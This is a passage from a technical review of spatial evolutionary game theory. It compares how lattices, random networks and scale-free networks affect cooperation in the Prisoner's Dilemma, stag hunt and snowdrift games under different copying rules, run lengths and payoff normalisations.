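Hauert used lattices of 51 by 51 players, each with four or eight neighbours. Either 20% or 80% of players cooperated at the start. After 24 generations, he averaged the share of cooperators over another 24. He tried three copying rules: imitate-the-best, a form of proportional imitation, and imitation with the player's own score included.

In most of the Prisoner's Dilemma range, everyone ended up defecting, as in a well-mixed population. Cooperators survived in a small region near S = 0 and T = 1, where the gain from exploiting and the loss from being exploited are small. With eight neighbours, this region extends roughly as far as cooperators can advance across a straight border with defectors, which they do if T < S + 5/3. With four neighbours, it extends roughly as far as a square block of cooperators can grow from its corners. A corner cooperator has two cooperating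 and two defecting neighbours and scores 2 + 2S, while a defector beside it scores T, so the block grows if T < 2 + 2S.

The region shrank as the copying rule became more random. Under the third rule, cooperators could hardly persist in the Prisoner's Dilemma at all.

Hauert described his general conclusions as robust to changes in the number of neighbours and the timing of revisions. He wrote that they appear "almost independent of the update rule of the lattice", by which he meant whether players revise all at once or one at a time. He called the copying rules "update rules of the players", and reported that randomness in these had a far larger effect than randomness in the timing. In their review, Roca and colleagues cite him as holding that the effect of lattices was almost independent of the update rule, which blurs the distinction between timing and copying rules.

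### Why the length of a run matters

Roca and colleagues also criticise Hauert's runs for lasting only 48 steps. They found that lattices of this size need well over 1,000 steps to settle when copying is partly random.

Hauert stopped early because a strategy needs about 25 generations to spread across a lattice of 51 by 51 players, so in a shorter run the lattice's limited size does not yet affect the pattern. He acknowledged that some games near the boundary between cooperation and defection take an extremely long time to settle, and that his method tends to overestimate the frequency of the rarer strategy.

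However, strategies spread that fast only under imitate-the-best, where a border can advance one row per step. In a stag hunt with S = −0.65 and T = 0.65 on an eight-neighbour lattice, a cooperator in the front row of a straight border scores 3.05 and the defector opposite scores 1.95. Under proportional imitation, the defector picks one of its three cooperating neighbours with probability 3/8 and then copies it with probability 1.1/13.2, so it switches about once in 32 steps. At that rate, the border would advance only one or two rows in 48 steps.

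Short runs can also make cooperators appear to survive where they are dying out. This risk is greatest in the weak form, because cooperation declines slowly there. In a well-mixed population with b = 1.5 and proportional imitation, if 80% of players cooperate at the start, the average share of cooperators between steps 24 and 48 is about 11%. In the donation game with the same temptation, it is about 0.2%. On a map of the payoff plane, the 11% could be mistaken for a benefit of the lattice.

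Roca and colleagues argue that researchers should check for effects of limited size by using a larger lattice, since a shorter run only introduces a new error. Lattice size matters partly because a larger lattice is more likely to start with a favourable group of cooperators. Under imitate-the-best with eight neighbours, a two-by-three block of cooperators is enough to take over the population in games where straight borders advance. If a third of 10,000 players cooperate at random, the lattice starts with about 27 such blocks on average. With 2,601 players and 20% cooperators, the average is about 0.3, although blocks can also form later.

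### The same map with longer runs

Roca and colleagues simulated 10,000 players for 10,000 steps in each run, which allows about 800 times as many revisions as one of Hauert's runs. They varied S from −1 to 1 and T from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.05, giving a grid of 41 by 41 games. They ran each game 100 times, usually starting with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors.

Hauert had compared each lattice with a well-mixed population, which differs from a lattice in two ways. Players on a lattice have few partners, and these partners are often linked to each other. To separate the two effects, Roca and colleagues also added random networks in which every player has the same number of neighbours as on the lattice. If a random network gives the same result as the lattice, having few fixed partners is enough to explain that result. Any difference between the two must come from how the links are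 arranged.

The table shows their results for the eight-neighbour lattice, compared with a well-mixed population.

| Copying rule | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag hunt | Snowdrift game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitate-the-best | Much more cooperation | Almost full cooperation | More cooperation in much of the region |
| Proportional imitation, either version | Almost no change | Much more cooperation | Somewhat less cooperation |
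| Imitation with own score | Almost no change | Slightly more cooperation | Almost no change |

Averaged over the whole Prisoner's Dilemma region, support for cooperation practically disappears under every rule except imitate-the-best. In the stag hunt, it persists under all the rules, though its size varies. The Fermi rule with β = 10 gives results close to those of proportional imitation, and the lattice has less effect as β falls.

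With four neighbours, lattices and random networks gave similar results under each rule, so the arrangement of links mattered little. With six or eight, the results differed sharply. Under proportional imitation, the effect of a random network faded as the number of neighbours rose, while the effect of a lattice grew.

Roca and colleagues attribute this to clustering, which is zero on the four-neighbour lattice but at least 0.4 on the other two. This resolves an earlier disagreement. Cohen, Riolo and Axelrod used four neighbours and found that random networks supported cooperation as well as lattices did, while Ifti and colleagues used eight and concluded that clustering was essential.

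Roca and colleagues also rewired about 1% of the links at random, which creates shortcuts across the lattice but preserves most of the clustering. Under all four rules they tried, the long-run results were almost the same as on the original lattice, but the population reached them sooner.

The two studies also disagree about the stag hunt. Hauert found that under the more random rules, lattices made the starting share of cooperators matter less. Cooperation won in more games than in a well-mixed population when 20% cooperated at the start, but in fewer when 80% did. Roca and colleagues found that lattices increased cooperation from every starting share they tried (one third, one half and two thirds), but they did not test 80%.

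### Three answers for the snowdrift game

The update rule also explains a contradiction in research on the snowdrift game. In 1996, Killingback and Doebeli found that a lattice increased cooperation. In 2004, Hauert and Doebeli found that it usually reduced cooperation. In 2005, Sysi-Aho and colleagues found that a lattice increased cooperation in the games where Hauert and Doebeli had seen it fall, and reduced it where they had seen it rise.

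Hauert (2004), in *Cooperation in structured populations*, explains how he and Doebeli reduced the game to one number. The two stranded drivers each gain b if someone clears the road, at a cost c that they share if both work. Two cooperators therefore earn b − c/2 each, a lone cooperator earns b − c, and a defector whose partner works earns b. Setting R to 1 and P to 0 gives

T = 1 + r and S = 1 − r, where r = c/(2b − c).

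Here r is a different ratio from the one in the donation game. As r rises from 0 to 1, the game moves along the line S = 2 − T from S = 1, T = 1 to S = 0, T = 2. This last point is at the end of the usual range of the weak form. In a well-mixed population, the share of cooperators along this line is 1 − r.

Sysi-Aho and colleagues followed the same line. Killingback and Doebeli studied the hawk–dove game, in which two animals compete for a resource. Hauert shows that the usual version of that game is equivalent to the drivers' game. If the resource is worth s and an injury reduces the payoff by i, then r is s/i. The different answers therefore come from the update rules rather than the payoffs.

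| Study | Update rule | Cooperation compared with a well-mixed population |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Killingback and Doebeli, 1996 | Imitate-the-best | Higher |
| Hauert and Doebeli, 2004 | Proportional imitation | Higher at low T, lower at medium and high T |
| Sysi-Aho and colleagues, 2005 | Best response | Lower at low T, higher at high T |

*Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game* (Doebeli and Hauert, 2005) repeats Hauert and Doebeli's earlier explanation of their result by the shape of the clusters. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperators form compact clusters and mostly meet each other. In the snowdrift game, the best reply is the opposite of what a neighbour does, so cooperators form thin branches with many defectors alongside. The paper also describes the harmful effect as robust to changes in the update rule.

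Roca and colleagues object that this explanation, used to contrast the 2004 result with Nowak and May's, would require clusters to suddenly behave differently at S = 0, where the two games meet, even though the payoffs change smoothly there. They therefore simulated both the weak form and the snowdrift line under each copying rule. When the rule was the same, the two curves had a similar shape, with lattices favouring cooperation at low T but not at high T. On the snowdrift line, lattices went from helping cooperation to harming it at about T = 1.7 under imitate-the-best and at about T = 1.15 under proportional imitation. Between these values, lattices help cooperation under the first rule and harm it under the second.

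Under best response, players don't compare scores with anyone. Sysi-Aho, Saramäki and colleagues used this rule on a lattice of 100 by 100 players in *Spatial snowdrift game with myopic agents*. In this game, a player should cooperate if the share of cooperators among its neighbours is below 1 − r, and defect if it is above. The number of cooperating neighbours must be a whole number, so the results change in steps as r passes multiples of 1/8.

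The whole numbers also help to explain the direction of the effect. At r = 0.1, a player with eight neighbours defects only if all eight cooperate, so once the pattern has settled, every cooperator has at least one defecting neighbour. A defector can be next to at most eight cooperators, so at least one player in nine defects and at most 89% cooperate, below the 90% in a well-mixed population. At r = 0.9, a player cooperates only if none of its neighbours does, so every defector has at least one cooperating neighbour. By the same argument, at least one player in nine (11%) cooperates, above the 10% in a well-mixed population.

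In simulations by Sysi-Aho and colleagues, the share of cooperators was about 70% at r = 0.2 and about 30% at r = 0.8, compared with 80% and 20% in a well-mixed population. Proportional imitation gives a very different result at r = 0.8. In *Invasion and expansion of cooperators in lattice populations*, Fu, Nowak and Hauert (2010) found that under this rule cooperators cannot spread through a lattice of defectors when r is above about 0.78, where a lone cooperator's score, 8(1 − r), falls below the 1 + r that each defector beside it earns.

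### Local density and triangles

Roca and colleagues explain the results for copying rules by the share of cooperators among a player's own neighbours, which they call the local density. In a well-mixed population, everyone faces the overall share x. On a lattice, each player faces a local share y, and with k neighbours the scores are

k[y + (1 − y)S] for a cooperator and kyT for a defector.

In the stag hunt, cooperating earns more than defecting when y, the share of cooperators among a player's opponents, is above S/(S + T − 1). With S = −0.65 and T = 0.65, this threshold is 0.65. A well-mixed population that starts with 50% cooperators is below the threshold, so it ends in defection. On an eight-neighbour lattice with the same start, about one player in seven has at least six cooperating neighbours by chance, enough to exceed it. Cooperators with fewer tend to disappear at first, while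 those in dense areas convert the defectors around them. Roca and colleagues show a run with proportional imitation in which the cooperators' clusters grew until everyone cooperated.

Triangles in the network allow these dense areas to spread. When a defector copies a neighbouring cooperator on the eight-neighbour lattice, the two have three other neighbours in common on average. Many of these are likely to be cooperators, because the copied player was doing well among cooperators, so the new cooperator starts with a high density of cooperators around it. On a four-neighbour lattice, the two have no neighbours in common, and in a large random network they rarely do. The new cooperator is then guaranteed only one cooperating neighbour, the one it copied.

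In the snowdrift game, the same clustering works against cooperation. Cooperators do better when they are rare, so an area with many cooperators favours defectors, who then break it up. If the share of cooperators around the average player is higher than the share in the whole population, the population settles at a lower overall share of cooperators. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a defector earns more than a cooperator with the same share of cooperators nearby, so raising that share equally for both leaves defectors ahead. Cooperators can gain only if they have a higher share of cooperators around them than do the defectors who compare scores with them.

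Clustering alone is not always enough to support cooperation. In their review, Roca and colleagues mention networks of tightly linked groups with few links between them, which have high clustering but behave much like the four-neighbour lattice. Later work attributed this to the lack of overlapping triangles through which cooperation can spread from one group to the next.

### How random copying changes a border

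Under proportional imitation, only a few front-row defectors switch in each step, so a straight border becomes uneven. Roca and colleagues therefore consider the condition for a straight border relevant only to imitate-the-best.

An uneven border changes the scores on both sides. When one defector switches, each cooperator beside it gains 1 − S, since a partner who used to defect now cooperates. Each defector beside it gains T. The cooperators gain more if

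T + S < 1.

This condition holds for every stag hunt, where S is negative and T is below 1, and fails for every snowdrift game. The donation game lies on the line T + S = 1, where the two gains are equal, and the weak Prisoner's Dilemma lies on the side where defectors gain more.

The table gives the chance of each change in one step under proportional imitation, starting from a straight border on an eight-neighbour lattice. If players copied their best neighbour instead, the border would advance in both games.

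| Change | Weak form, b = 1.3 | Stag hunt, S = −0.65, T = 0.65 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A defector on the straight border starts to cooperate | 4.0% | 3.1% |
| A defector beside a lone new cooperator starts to cooperate | 1.9% | 4.4% |
| The new cooperator returns to defecting | 5.3% | 8.0% |

When the first defector switches to cooperation, the defectors beside it become less likely to follow in the weak form and more likely to follow in the stag hunt. These figures do not predict which strategy will win, because new cooperators often switch back in both games. But they show why an uneven border can slow the spread of cooperators in one game and speed it up in another, which fits the difference Roca and colleagues found between the stag hunt and the snowdrift game.

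### What the weak form alone would have shown

Varying only b in the weak Prisoner's Dilemma is enough to show that the copying rule matters, because cooperators survive at much higher temptations under imitate-the-best than under proportional imitation. But it can't show that lattices sometimes reduce cooperation. In a well-mixed population, cooperators die out at every b above 1, so a lattice can only help them or make no difference.

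The weak Prisoner's Dilemma also excludes the stag hunt, where support for cooperation is most robust. Even when b is below 1, it covers only the boundary of the stag hunt, where a well-mixed population already cooperates fully.

Within the Prisoner's Dilemma, the effect of the number of neighbours depends on S, so a curve at S = 0 alone can mislead. By the rough limits in Hauert's study, cooperation in the weak form (S = 0) persists up to b = 2 with four neighbours, but only up to b = 5/3 with eight. In the donation game, both limits are T = 4/3. At S = −0.5, cooperators can still grow up to about T = 1.17 with eight neighbours, but not at any T above 1 with four.

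In Roca and colleagues' simulations of imitate-the-best, the share of cooperators at exactly b = 1.4 is out of line with the shares at 1.3999 and 1.4001, because at 1.4 a defector with five cooperating neighbours earns the same as a cooperator with seven. A researcher who sampled that value could mistake the effect of this tie for a trend.

### Later evidence

Hauert (2006), in *Spatial effects in social dilemmas*, used much longer runs, with 5,000 generations for the population to settle and 1,000 for measurement. The game was also different, with players meeting in groups of five drawn from their neighbourhood and each cooperator paying a cost to produce a benefit for the whole group. Each further contribution was worth less than the one before. Depending on the costs and on how quickly the value of further contributions fell, the game resembled either the Prisoner's Dilemma or the snowdrift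 game.

The table shows the share of cooperators for one game of each kind on an eight-neighbour lattice.

| Type of game | Well-mixed | Proportional imitation | Birth-death | Death-birth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0 | About a third | About 18% | About 90% |
| Snowdrift game | 50% | About a third | Well above 50% | Well above 50% |

In snowdrift games, proportional imitation reduced cooperation while the two biological rules increased it. Across the whole range of these games, the lattice's harm to cooperation almost disappeared under death-birth updating. This agrees with Roca and colleagues that the update rule can determine whether a lattice helps or harms cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, cooperators survived under all three rules, so their survival in Hauert's earlier study was not just a result of short runs. They survived only within a small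 range of costs, which changed little from rule to rule, although their numbers varied greatly.

Fu and colleagues report similar results for the donation game. With eight neighbours and proportional imitation, cooperators can spread from a large enough cluster when the benefit is more than about 6.7 times the cost (c/b below about 0.15). Under imitate-the-best, cooperators advance along a straight border when the benefit is more than four times the cost. These limits correspond to normalised temptations of about 1.18 and 1.33. Under proportional imitation, cooperators can therefore spread in only a small part of the Prisoner's Dilemma region, and averaging over the whole region hides this.

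Fu and colleagues also tested the argument about cluster shapes in the same study. They used one copying rule for both games and still found compact clusters in the donation game and thin, branching ones in the snowdrift game when conditions were hard for cooperators. They report that the results also hold under the Fermi rule. The shapes therefore depend on the game. But the examples they show in which cooperators are closest to extinction are far apart in the payoff plane, at about S = −0.16 and T = 1.16 for the donation game and S = 0.3 and T = 1.7 for the snowdrift game. Clusters can differ between these points without changing suddenly at S = 0, so this finding is compatible with the objection by Roca and colleagues.

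## Scaling, shifting and averaging the payoffs

Hauert, and Roca and colleagues, set R to 1 and P to 0 before mapping the payoff plane, and the weak form also uses these values. In the replicator equation, this choice of unit and zero point affects only the speed of change. In other models it can change the outcome, because the unit determines how much the noise in copying matters and the zero point can determine whether players with many neighbours do well or badly.

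### Multiplying payoffs and adding a constant

Suppose a modeller multiplies every payoff by a positive number a and then adds a constant d. If each player has k neighbours and adds up its payoffs, a score of π becomes aπ + kd. The difference between two players' scores becomes

(aπ_j + kd) − (aπ_i + kd) = a(π_j − π_i).

The constant cancels, so it has no effect under any rule that depends only on score differences.

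Multiplying the payoffs by a also leaves proportional imitation unchanged. Its copying probability is (π_j − π_i)/Φ, where Φ is k times the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs. Both the score difference and the gap become a times as large, so the probability stays the same. If the modeller keeps Φ fixed, every copying probability is multiplied by a. When players revise one at a time, this changes only how long the process takes, as long as no probability exceeds 1.

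Under the Fermi rule, the copying probability becomes

p = 1/(1 + exp[−aβ(π_j − π_i)]).

Multiplying all payoffs by a gives the original rule with selection strength aβ instead of β. Doubling the payoffs has the same effect as doubling β, or halving the noise K = 1/β. A modeller who divides the payoffs by R − P has to multiply β by R − P to keep the same behaviour. For example, if the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0 and β = 1, the equivalent normalised game has β = 2.

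Under death-birth updating with fitness equal to payoff, by contrast, multiplying every payoff by a has no effect, because a cancels from F_C/(F_C + F_D), but adding a constant changes the probability. In the earlier example, a defector has one cooperating neighbour, which scores 3, and three defecting neighbours, which score 0, 0 and 1.5. If the defector dies, a cooperator replaces it with probability 3/4.5, or 0.67. Adding 1 to every payoff raises each neighbour's score by 4, and the probability falls to 7/20.5, or 0.34. Adding 10 instead lowers it to 0.26, barely above the 0.25 of a random choice.

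This is exactly the same as weakening selection. If fitness is 1 − w + wπ and every score rises by D, fitness becomes 1 − w + wD + wπ. Dividing everyone's fitness by 1 + wD leaves the probabilities unchanged and gives 1 − w′ + w′π, where

w′ = w/(1 + wD).

In the example, w = 1 and D = 4, so adding 1 to each payoff reduces the strength of selection from 1 to 0.2.

*Coevolution of strategies and update rules in the Prisoner's Dilemma game* (Cardillo, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues, 2010) includes a payoff-proportional rule and uses the weak form of the game. Adding any positive constant to the payoffs in that form would give neighbours a chance of copying a player who scores 0. When S is negative, modellers who use such a rule have to add a constant. If the constant depends on S, selection is stronger in some parts of the payoff plane than in others.

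| Rule, with equal degrees | All payoffs multiplied by a | A constant added to all payoffs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitate-the-best | No effect | No effect |
| Proportional imitation | No effect | No effect |
| Fermi rule | β becomes aβ | No effect |
| Death-birth, fitness equal to payoff | No effect | A positive constant weakens selection |
| Best response | No effect | No effect |
| Logit rule | β becomes aβ | No effect |

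### Noise as a second parameter

Under the Fermi rule, setting R = 1 means that K measures noise as a fraction of the reward. K is a second parameter, which a graph against b does not show. In simulations by Szabó and Tőke, cooperators died out at b = 1.85 when K was 0.1. If the reward were 10 instead of 1, a population with K = 1 would behave the same way, and its cooperators would die out at T = 18.5.

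Szabó and Tőke also found a lower threshold. At K = 0.5, cooperators take over the whole lattice when b is below about 1.27, and they coexist with defectors between that value and the upper threshold of 1.66. When each player has eight neighbours instead of four, cooperators die out before b reaches 1.4 at all three noise levels they tried (0.02, 0.1 and 0.5). Under imitate-the-best on the same lattice, cooperators still make up about a third of the population at temptations just below 2.

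These thresholds also depend on self-play. Szolnoki and colleagues used the same four neighbours and K = 0.5 but left self-play out, and in their simulations cooperators had already died out at b = 1.07.

Estimating such a threshold precisely takes a large lattice. In Szabó and Tőke's simulations, which used up to a million players, the share of cooperators near the upper threshold is roughly proportional to the 0.58 power of the distance between b and the threshold. Halving that distance cuts the share by only about a third, so the curve drops very steeply close to the threshold. The last cooperators are in scattered colonies, which can all disappear by chance if the lattice is small.

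Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki measured the critical temptation over a wide range of noise, K, without self-play, in *Phase diagrams for an evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on two-dimensional lattices* (2005). On the square lattice with four neighbours, the critical temptation is highest at about K = 0.32 and falls to 1 as K goes to zero or becomes very large. If the temptation is slightly above 1, cooperators therefore die out when noise is very low, survive at intermediate noise, and die out again when noise is high.

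They compared this with two other lattices on which everyone has four neighbours. One is the Kagome lattice, a pattern of triangles that touch at their corners, so each player belongs to two triangles. Its critical temptation is 3/2 when noise is close to zero and keeps falling as noise increases. The other consists of groups of four players who are all linked to each other, with one link from each player to another group. It gives almost the same curve as the square lattice.

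Vukov, Szabó and Szolnoki, in *Cooperation in noisy case*, added two random networks, again with four neighbours each.

| Network | Clustering coefficient | Critical temptation as noise goes to zero | Noise at which it is highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Square lattice | 0 | 1 | About 0.32 |
| Linked groups of four | 1/2 | 1 | Close to that of the square lattice |
| Random network with few short loops | 0 | 1 | About 0.37 |
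| Kagome lattice | 1/3 | 3/2 | Zero |
| Random network of triangles joined at corners | 1/3 | About 3/2 | Zero |

Only the ratio of noise to payoffs matters, so scaling up all the payoffs has the same effect as reducing the noise, K. On the Kagome lattice, this lets cooperators survive at higher relative temptations. On the square lattice, it helps cooperators until K/R falls to about 0.32 and harms them below that.

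### Why some networks have a best noise level

The clustering coefficient does not explain the difference, since the linked groups of four have the highest coefficient in the table but behave like the square lattice. Szabó and colleagues conjecture that cooperators survive at very low noise if overlapping triangles form a connected path through the whole network. Their preliminary results for the triangular lattice and the eight-neighbour square lattice fit this, as do the cubic and honeycomb lattices, which have no triangles and where cooperators die out as noise goes to zero. They note one exception, a line of players each linked to the two nearest players on either side. The triangles overlap all along the line, but the population switches abruptly from full cooperation to full defection as b rises.

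Vukov and colleagues explain how cooperation spreads through triangles that share a corner. Suppose the three members of one triangle cooperate and everyone else defects. Each cooperator scores 2 and each defector next to them scores b, so one of these defectors is likely to copy a cooperator. The original cooperator's score then rises to 3. These two players share a second triangle with another defector, which now exploits both of them and scores 2b. If b < 3/2, the original cooperator scores more than this last defector, which is then likely to copy it. That completes a second triangle of cooperators, and the process can continue.

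On the square lattice, a defector that exploits both an old and a new cooperator is not a neighbor of the cooperator whose score rose. In a two-by-two block of cooperators at b = 1.03, each cooperator scores 2, and a defector next to the block scores 1.03. If that defector switches, the cooperator it copied rises to 3. But the defector that touches both the new cooperator and a different member of the block now scores 2.06, while those two cooperators score 1 and 2. With almost no noise, it will copy neither of them, and it may convert them to defection.

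A little noise makes this small lead matter less. When the defector compares itself with the cooperator that scores 2, it copies that neighbour with a probability of 0.2% at K = 0.01 and 45% at K = 0.32. Larger differences still matter at K = 0.32, where a defector that scores 1.03 copies a cooperator that scores 2 with a probability of 95%. At K = 10, both probabilities are close to 50%, and payoffs hardly affect copying.

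The linked groups of four have plenty of triangles, but a successful group cannot pass its advantage on. Suppose everyone in one group cooperates, and a defector in the next group copies its cooperating neighbour. The new cooperator scores 1, while the three defectors in its own group each score b by exploiting it. Its link to the successful group doesn't connect those defectors to that group, so the only cooperator they can copy earns less than they do.

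Longer loops hinder cooperation even where triangles help it. Two growing branches of cooperators may meet at a defector, who exploits both and then scores too much to switch to cooperating. This happens less often on random networks, which have few short loops. Above about K = 0.4, the random network without triangles has the highest critical temptation of the four networks that Vukov and colleagues compared. Their comparison did not include the linked groups of four.

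### When some players have many more neighbours

On all these networks, every player has the same number of links. In 2005, Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco instead used scale-free networks, which have a few highly connected players, or hubs. One of their methods adds players one at a time, and each newcomer is more likely to link to players who already have many links. They used the weak form with summed payoffs and proportional imitation.

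Tomassini, Luthi and Pestelacci (2007) reproduced the result with 10,000 players in *Social Dilemmas and Cooperation in Complex Networks*, and found that cooperation remained high for all b from 1 to 2. Cardillo and colleagues report that on networks where degrees are similar, cooperation survives under this kind of copying only up to about b = 1.2. Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006) found that unequal degrees also favour cooperation in other social dilemmas.

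The explanation is that hubs tend to end up cooperating, and to stay that way, because being copied raises a cooperating hub's score and lowers a defecting hub's. Suppose a hub has 20 neighbours, half of whom cooperate, and b = 1.5. The hub scores 10 if it cooperates and 15 if it defects. A player with two neighbours can score at most 3, so the hub is likely to be copied either way. If all its neighbours copy its cooperation, its score rises to 20. If they all copy its defection, its score drops to 0, and its strategy becomes easy to replace.

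The outcome then depends heavily on what the hubs do. Tomassini and colleagues let populations settle at b = 1.8, then switched one to five hubs from cooperation to defection. About a sixth of the populations did not return to their previous level of cooperation. Switching a few randomly chosen players had no lasting effect.

Under imitate-the-best, cooperation is also high on scale-free networks but falls at high b and varies more from run to run. When all players revised simultaneously at b = 1.8, about a fifth of the runs never recovered from the initial drop in cooperation. A defecting hub can convert all its neighbours in a single step, before their defection has reduced its score. When players revised one at a time, cooperation was higher and much steadier.

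### Adding a constant when degrees differ

If degrees are unequal, the constant no longer cancels from the difference between two summed scores. Adding 1 to every payoff raises the score of a player with 20 neighbours by 20 and that of a player with two neighbours by 2. Luthi, Tomassini and Pestelacci (2009), in *Evolutionary Games on Networks and Payoff Invariance Under Replicator Dynamics*, show that a constant d adds

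d(k_j − k_i)/(gk_max)

to the ratio that determines copying under proportional imitation, where g is the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs and k_max is the larger of the two degrees. The probability itself is zero if the whole ratio is negative.

For example, take a cooperating hub with 20 neighbours, half of them cooperators, and let b be 1.5. One of its neighbours is a defector with two links, one to the hub and one to another defector. The table shows what happens when either the hub or this neighbour compares itself with the other.

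| Constant added to every payoff | Hub's score | Defector's score | Chance that the defector copies the hub | Chance that the hub copies the defector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | −10 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 0 | 10 | 1.5 | 0.28 | 0 |
| 1 | 30 | 3.5 | 0.88 | 0 |

All three versions have the same equilibria and the same position in the payoff plane, but cooperation tends to spread from the hub in two of them, while defection tends to spread to the hub in the third.

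When payoffs are summed, a player earns zero from a link it does not have, so setting P = 0 assumes that mutual defection is worth exactly as much as no interaction. This is easy to miss because P = 0 looks like a harmless choice of zero point. With the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a defecting hub with 20 defecting neighbours scores 20, and a cooperator with two cooperating neighbours scores 6. After normalisation, the hub scores 0 and the cooperator scores 2, so the cooperator now has the higher score.

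Masuda (2007), in *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation*, represents a shift in the payoffs as a participation cost h, which is subtracted from all four payoffs each time a player takes part in a game. The game then has three free parameters, T, S and h, instead of two. The standard payoffs correspond to a normalised game with h = −0.5, because each link brings a bonus worth half of R − P.

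Masuda compared scale-free networks of 5,000 players with random networks where everyone had eight neighbours, the average on the scale-free networks. The cost, h, made no difference when everyone had the same number of neighbours. On scale-free networks, players with more neighbours earned more when h was below about 0.24 and less when it was above. At h = 0.3, scale-free networks supported more cooperation than the random networks only up to T = 1.4. At h = 0.6 the limit was T = 1.1, and at h = 1 the advantage had disappeared. Masuda reports qualitatively similar results for the donation game.

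When h was 2 or more, about half the players still cooperated after 5,000 generations, almost regardless of T, but this outcome was not stable. Players with few neighbours lost the least, so they had little reason to copy others, and some kept their initial strategies for more than 300,000 generations. A researcher who looked only at the share of cooperators after 5,000 generations could mistake this slow change for a sign that the network supports cooperation.

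Tomassini and colleagues likewise found that subtracting 1 from all payoffs, equivalent to h = 1, reduced cooperation on scale-free networks. Adding 5 made the outcome unpredictable, with high cooperation in some runs and widespread defection in others. This is probably because a large bonus protects hubs whether they cooperate or defect. A defecting hub normally loses its influence when its neighbours copy it, but with the bonus, a hub with 20 defecting neighbours still scores 100, while a player with two neighbours can score at most 13 at b = 1.5.

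Luthi and colleagues plot the effect of shifting the payoffs in the snowdrift game, and say that the Prisoner's Dilemma and stag hunt behave similarly. Subtracting 1 from the payoffs left scale-free networks with less cooperation than lattices, while adding 1 left them with about as much as random networks.

Luthi and colleagues propose subtracting from each payoff the amount a player could guarantee itself, before adding up the results. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this amount is P, which a player can guarantee by defecting. Any constant added to every payoff then cancels, but hubs can still earn more than other players. In simulations with S = 0 and P between 0 and 1, scale-free networks still supported considerable cooperation, though less than with ordinary sums, which include a bonus of P for each link. The proposal changes nothing in the weak form, where P is already 0. It makes the results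 consistent by always treating mutual defection as worth no more than having no link, which may not be true of the situation being modelled.

The copying rule can also protect hubs. In the weak form, suppose a cooperator has k neighbours, where k is at least 3, and all of them are defectors with three cooperating neighbours each. The cooperator scores 0 and each defector scores 3b. Under the rule that Santos and Pacheco used, the cooperator switches with probability 3/k, because the rule divides by the larger of the two players' degrees. With 20 neighbours, it switches only 15% of the time. Luthi and colleagues consider this unreasonable and divide instead by the largest possible score difference between the two players. The cooperator then switches with probability 1, however many neighbours it has.

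Adding a constant d to every payoff does not affect best response or the logit rule. Under both rules, a player with k neighbours compares the total payoffs that two strategies would earn against those same neighbours, so the constant adds kd to both totals and cancels.

### Adding up or averaging

Dividing each player's score by its degree also removes the effect of adding a constant to the payoffs, because adding 1 to every payoff raises everyone's average by 1. Averaging removes hubs' advantage too. According to Masuda, a 2006 study by Santos and Pacheco found that averaging weakens the support for cooperation on networks with unequal degrees. In Tomassini and colleagues' simulations with averaged payoffs, cooperation on scale-free networks fell to about the level of lattices and random networks.

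To study the cases in between, Tomassini and colleagues divided each score by k^d, where d = 0 gives the sum and d = 1 the average. At every temptation between 1 and 2, cooperation declined steadily as d increased. The advantage of scale-free networks therefore depends on how much more hubs earn, rather than on unequal degrees alone.

Averaging payoffs instead of summing them helps players with few neighbours. For example, a cooperating hub with 19 cooperating neighbours and one defecting neighbour averages 0.95. If the defector has no other links, it averages b. At b = 1.5, a hub that compares the two averages copies the defector with probability 0.37. With summed payoffs, the hub would lead by 19 to 1.5.

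When every player has k neighbours, averaging divides all scores by k. This has no effect under proportional imitation or imitate-the-best, but under the Fermi rule it is the same as multiplying the noise K by k. With four neighbours, K = 0.4 and summed payoffs give the same results as K = 0.1 and averaged payoffs. Two studies that report the same K may therefore use different amounts of noise relative to their payoffs.

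Ichinose and Sayama (2014), in *Invasion of cooperation in scale-free networks*, asked whether cooperation could spread if nobody cooperated at first. Players changed strategy at random with a probability of 0.005 per step. Summed payoffs again led to more cooperation than averaged payoffs, but the gap narrowed as the average degree rose from 4 to 16. A higher degree reduced cooperation with summed payoffs, because new cooperators had more defecting neighbours to exploit them, but increased it with averaged payoffs, because a rare cooperator was more likely to be linked to another one.

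Ichinose and Sayama also replaced the weak form with a donation game, setting the cost to b − 1 so that R stayed at 1 and b was both the benefit and the temptation. Cooperation then dropped sharply and survived only at low values of b, around 1.1. So the high cooperation they found on scale-free networks with the weak form depended both on exploited cooperators losing nothing and on hubs adding up their payoffs.

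The appropriate calculation depends on what a link represents. Adding up payoffs suits cases where each extra partner brings extra interactions, as when a trader with more customers makes more deals. It also suits biological models where every encounter adds to the number of offspring. Luthi and colleagues note that most studies add up payoffs, and argue that people with many contacts have managed to establish and maintain them.

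Averaging payoffs suits cases where everyone has about the same number of interactions in a given time, so that people with many contacts meet each one less often. It may also suit cases where imitators notice how well a typical interaction goes instead of how much someone earns in total. Luthi and colleagues add that averages roughly capture the cost of maintaining relationships. But if that cost is known, subtracting it from each payoff, as Masuda does, represents it more directly.

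Tomassini and colleagues also question where the scale-free network comes from. The usual method of building one adds links at no cost, and the players start the game on a finished network that happens to favour cooperation. If links had a cost, it would affect both the payoffs and which links players formed.

The cost of cooperating may not grow with the number of partners either. In an ordinary donation game, a cooperator with 20 neighbours incurs the cost 20 times. *Population Structure Induces a Symmetry Breaking Favoring the Emergence of Cooperation* (Pacheco, Pinheiro and Santos, 2009) instead gives every cooperator the same total cost, divided equally among its games. This greatly increased cooperation. This model could describe someone with a fixed amount of time or money to share among any number of people.

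## Exact conditions when payoffs matter little

Most of the thresholds so far come from simulations, or from comparing the scores of a few players at a border. Mathematicians can derive conditions for whole networks if players copy each other almost at random and payoffs only slightly change the chance of being copied. In this limit, known as weak selection, w is close to 0 in the fitness formula F = 1 − w + wπ, or β is close to 0 in the Fermi rule. The limit suits cases where the game is one of many influences on success.

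### The structure coefficient

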